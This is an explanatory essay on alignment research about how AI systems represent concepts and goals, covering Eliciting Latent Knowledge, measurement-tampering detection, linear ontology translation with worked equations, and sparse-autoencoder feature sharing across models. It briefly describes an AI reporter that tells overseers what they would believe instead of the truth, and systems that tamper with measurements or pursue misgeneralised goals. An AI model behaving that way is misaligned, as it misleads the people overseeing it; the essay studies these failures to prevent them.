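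Armstrong is fairly hopeful about a related problem, in which an AI trained on videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos because "videos like these" best fits its training data. He told AXRP that the next strongest candidate goal might be the real happiness of the people filmed, since a good world-model would already contain those people. Ruling out the videos could then leave roughly the intended goal. He said he strongly believed this but had not proved it. One reason for doubt is that "whatever a viewer would take for happy people" also fits the videos, and ruling out the videos would not rule out staged happiness.

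### When people can't label the difficult cases

The direct translator and the human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge* both fit the correctly labelled cases but disagree about a convincing fake in the vault, just as the face rule and the word rule disagree about a smiling face with "sad" printed on it. A person can label that face correctly, but nobody watching the video can correctly label the fake, so asking for a few more labels would favour the human simulator, which is the wrong candidate.

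Disagreement between candidates could still serve as a warning. If one head predicts that the diamond is there and another predicts that it is gone, the guards can investigate. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a benchmark for measurement tampering, where a system has to detect when its measurements no longer reflect what happened. ACE was competitive with other methods even though it had no access to the untrusted measurements. They describe this as an early application.

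The difficulty begins because the owner thinks in terms of diamonds, vaults and thieves, while the predictor has learned whatever internal variables help it forecast the video. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values. One of its examples is a network that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Another is young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a tall glass and a wide one, and believe the tall glass holds more. A child and an adult could both want to share juice equally and still disagree about which division is equal.

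Using the same words is weak evidence of shared concepts. Rane and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and every later sighting would fit all three. People can narrow down the possible meanings because they have similar bodies, share experiences and talk to each other. Rane and colleagues want AI systems to keep adjusting their concepts through conversation too. This would help more with wolves and snow, where a person can notice the mistake, than with the vault, where the AI has information the person can't check.

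### Must a solution answer ambiguous questions?

The discussion that produced the mirror-image dog also contains a general argument that a complete solution may be impossible. Imagine a procedure for automated ontology identification, which takes a predictor and some labelled cases and produces a reporter that answers a yes-or-no question. The procedure makes two guarantees:

- The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
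- The reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case beyond those that people could label.

Because a "yes" is always right, we can add the new case to the labelled set and run the procedure again. If both guarantees hold every time, repeating this eventually finds every case where the true answer is "yes". A finite set of ordinary examples would then settle even the case of the mirror-image dog, which seemed to depend on what people value. This is a reason to doubt that any procedure can keep both guarantees for every case, though it is not a formal contradiction.

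Critics reply that the guarantees should apply only where the question has a clear answer. If they also cover ambiguous cases, they were implausible from the start, and repeating the procedure adds nothing to the puzzle. If they cover only clear cases, the repetition stops when those run out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* asks only for answers to unambiguous questions. Many cases in the vault are clear but hard for people to check, so a reporter that handled only those would still be very useful.

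The critics are right about what a solution has to answer, but the reporter would still have to identify the unclear cases. Someone who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules would see no reason to treat reflecting a dog differently from rotating it. A reporter limited to what follows logically from its examples would answer few questions about new situations.

### Recovering a person's features from a richer model

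Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out conditions under which an AI can infer a person's values even though it uses different features. They assume that a person values a course of events by adding up its features. If λ lists how strongly each feature is present and R lists how much the person values one unit of each, the total value is

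G = R · λ

Suppose the AI describes the same events with a longer list of features, λ̂. A linear ontology translation is a fixed table of numbers, Ψ, that recovers the person's features as weighted sums of the AI's:

λ = Ψλ̂

So G = R · Ψλ̂ = (ΨᵀR) · λ̂, where Ψᵀ is Ψ with its rows and columns swapped. The AI can therefore express the person's values in terms of its own features, where each entry of ΨᵀR is the value of one unit of the corresponding feature.

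For instance, a person may count frogs while the AI counts lowland frogs and mountain frogs separately. The person's count is the sum of the AI's two counts, so Ψ is the row (1, 1). If each frog is worth 1 to the person, each lowland frog and each mountain frog is worth 1 in the AI's terms.

The AI doesn't know R or Ψ in advance, so it has to infer the values from the person's feedback. Let a be the value of a lowland frog and b the value of a mountain frog. If the person gives a score of 103 to a reserve with 100 lowland frogs and 3 mountain frogs, then

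100a + 3b = 103

The intended answer, a = b = 1, satisfies this equation, but so does a = 0.73, b = 10. A second reserve, with 50 lowland frogs, 20 mountain frogs and a score of 70, adds the equation 50a + 20b = 70. Only a = b = 1 satisfies both.

Lang and Forré call a model complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity of this kind. A model is complete if, for example, every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the combinations the person believed she was judging. They prove that an AI using a complete model recovers the right values if its model can also represent every pattern of values and feedback that the person's own model allows. A linear translation guarantees that it can represent these patterns, provided the same table also converts the AI's account of what the person believes into her actual beliefs.

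The part about beliefs matters because people misjudge what they see. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw. Her ratings then contain no information about how much she dislikes such flaws, so an AI could conclude that she likes them. Adding one piece of code whose flaw she notices solves the problem, even if she still overlooks the first flaw. But the AI has to know which flaw she noticed and which she missed.

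A richer model also leaves at least as much ambiguity as the person's own model, so it may need more feedback. Extra assumptions can make up for this. In another example, a robot hand presses a button on a grid of four squares, and the person sees the scene from an angle that hides part of the hand's position. The feedback determines the reward if the AI assumes that rotated and reflected scenes have equal value, but not otherwise. This assumption is harmless in the button example but would be disastrous in the dog example.

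Some values also don't fit a linear translation. Suppose the AI has one feature for whether the lowland frogs survive and another for whether the mountain frogs survive, each 0 or 1, and the person's feature is whether both survive. If only one species survives, the translation must give 0, so each feature's weight must be 0. But then it also gives 0 when both survive, when it should give 1. The AI would need "both survive" as an additional feature.

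Lang and Forré propose using the internal features of large AI models as the richer list, but they don't test this. Even if it worked, it would recover only how the person valued things in her own terms, not how she would divide that value after a split.

### Do different networks have the same features?

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for a language model's features. The language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of patterns in those numbers and reconstructs each list from a few entries. Some entries respond to a single word and others to a topic or tone.

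Researchers choose the dictionary's size, and a larger dictionary may divide one broad entry into several narrow ones. This is called feature splitting. If an agent attached a fixed value to each entry, its values would change whenever someone enlarged the dictionary. A conservation plan that gives 10 units to every species has the same problem.

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, cite earlier findings that separately trained autoencoders learn mostly different entries even when only their random starting points differ. The team therefore trained one dictionary for four language models of roughly a billion parameters each, all from different developers. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its numbers into dictionary entries, and its own decoder, which converts them back.

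On average, the shared dictionary accounted for 80.3 percent of the variation in the models' numbers, compared with 83.1 percent for dictionaries made separately for each model. For a typical piece of text, each of the four models' encoders selected 128 entries, 59 of which were common to all four. An entry's strength in one model had a median correlation of 0.785 with its strength in another.

This is good evidence that a common vocabulary can describe all four models, but weaker evidence that they developed the same concepts independently. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that the training rewarded the encoders for choosing the same entries and for reconstructing one another's numbers. The models had also learned from broadly similar text.

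The researchers then ran a better test by freezing the dictionary and attaching new models to it. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, had a design unlike any of the first four. Its reconstruction was 97 percent as good as with a dictionary of its own, and it used the old entries in much the same contexts. However, the researchers had trained its encoder to match the first four models' choices. The result shows that the new model's numbers can be translated into the old vocabulary, which is what an agent with an old goal would need, but the model might not have arrived at that vocabulary by itself.

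The researchers also attached a version of one of the original models that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. It did slightly better with the shared dictionary than with its own, at 100.6 percent. This suggests the features survived the extra training, though the result comes from only one model.

The entries' meanings carried over between models better than their functions did. When a description clearly fitted an entry in one model, it usually fitted the same entry in the others, but few entries had such a clear description. Ognev and colleagues also scored how each entry related to a model's inputs and how it affected the model's outputs. Between models, these scores had average correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48. Two models can therefore have an entry for the same concept and use it differently. If a goal depended on what an entry does, moving the goal to another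 model could change the agent's behaviour even though the entry's description stayed the same.

The experiments used small models, English text and one layer of each model. The dictionary also contained two separate entries for the word "United", so even a shared dictionary doesn't determine how many concepts there are.

### Changing a belief and measuring a value

None of these experiments changes what a model believes about a category and then measures what it values. Researchers could do this by training one copy of a language model on documents stating that giraffes are a single species and another on similar documents stating that there are four. After checking that each copy uses its new belief when answering other questions, they could ask each to divide 120 units of conservation money among giraffes and 11 other animals.

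A copy that gave every species an equal share would raise giraffes from 10 units to 32 after learning that they had been split into several species, while a copy that valued individual animals would leave them at 10. A third copy, trained on documents that only renamed the giraffe, would show how much of any change came from the name. The documents would have to leave out extinction risk, because learning that some giraffes were rare would give a model a separate reason to spend more on them. Even then, a small increase might be a reasonable response to the discovery.
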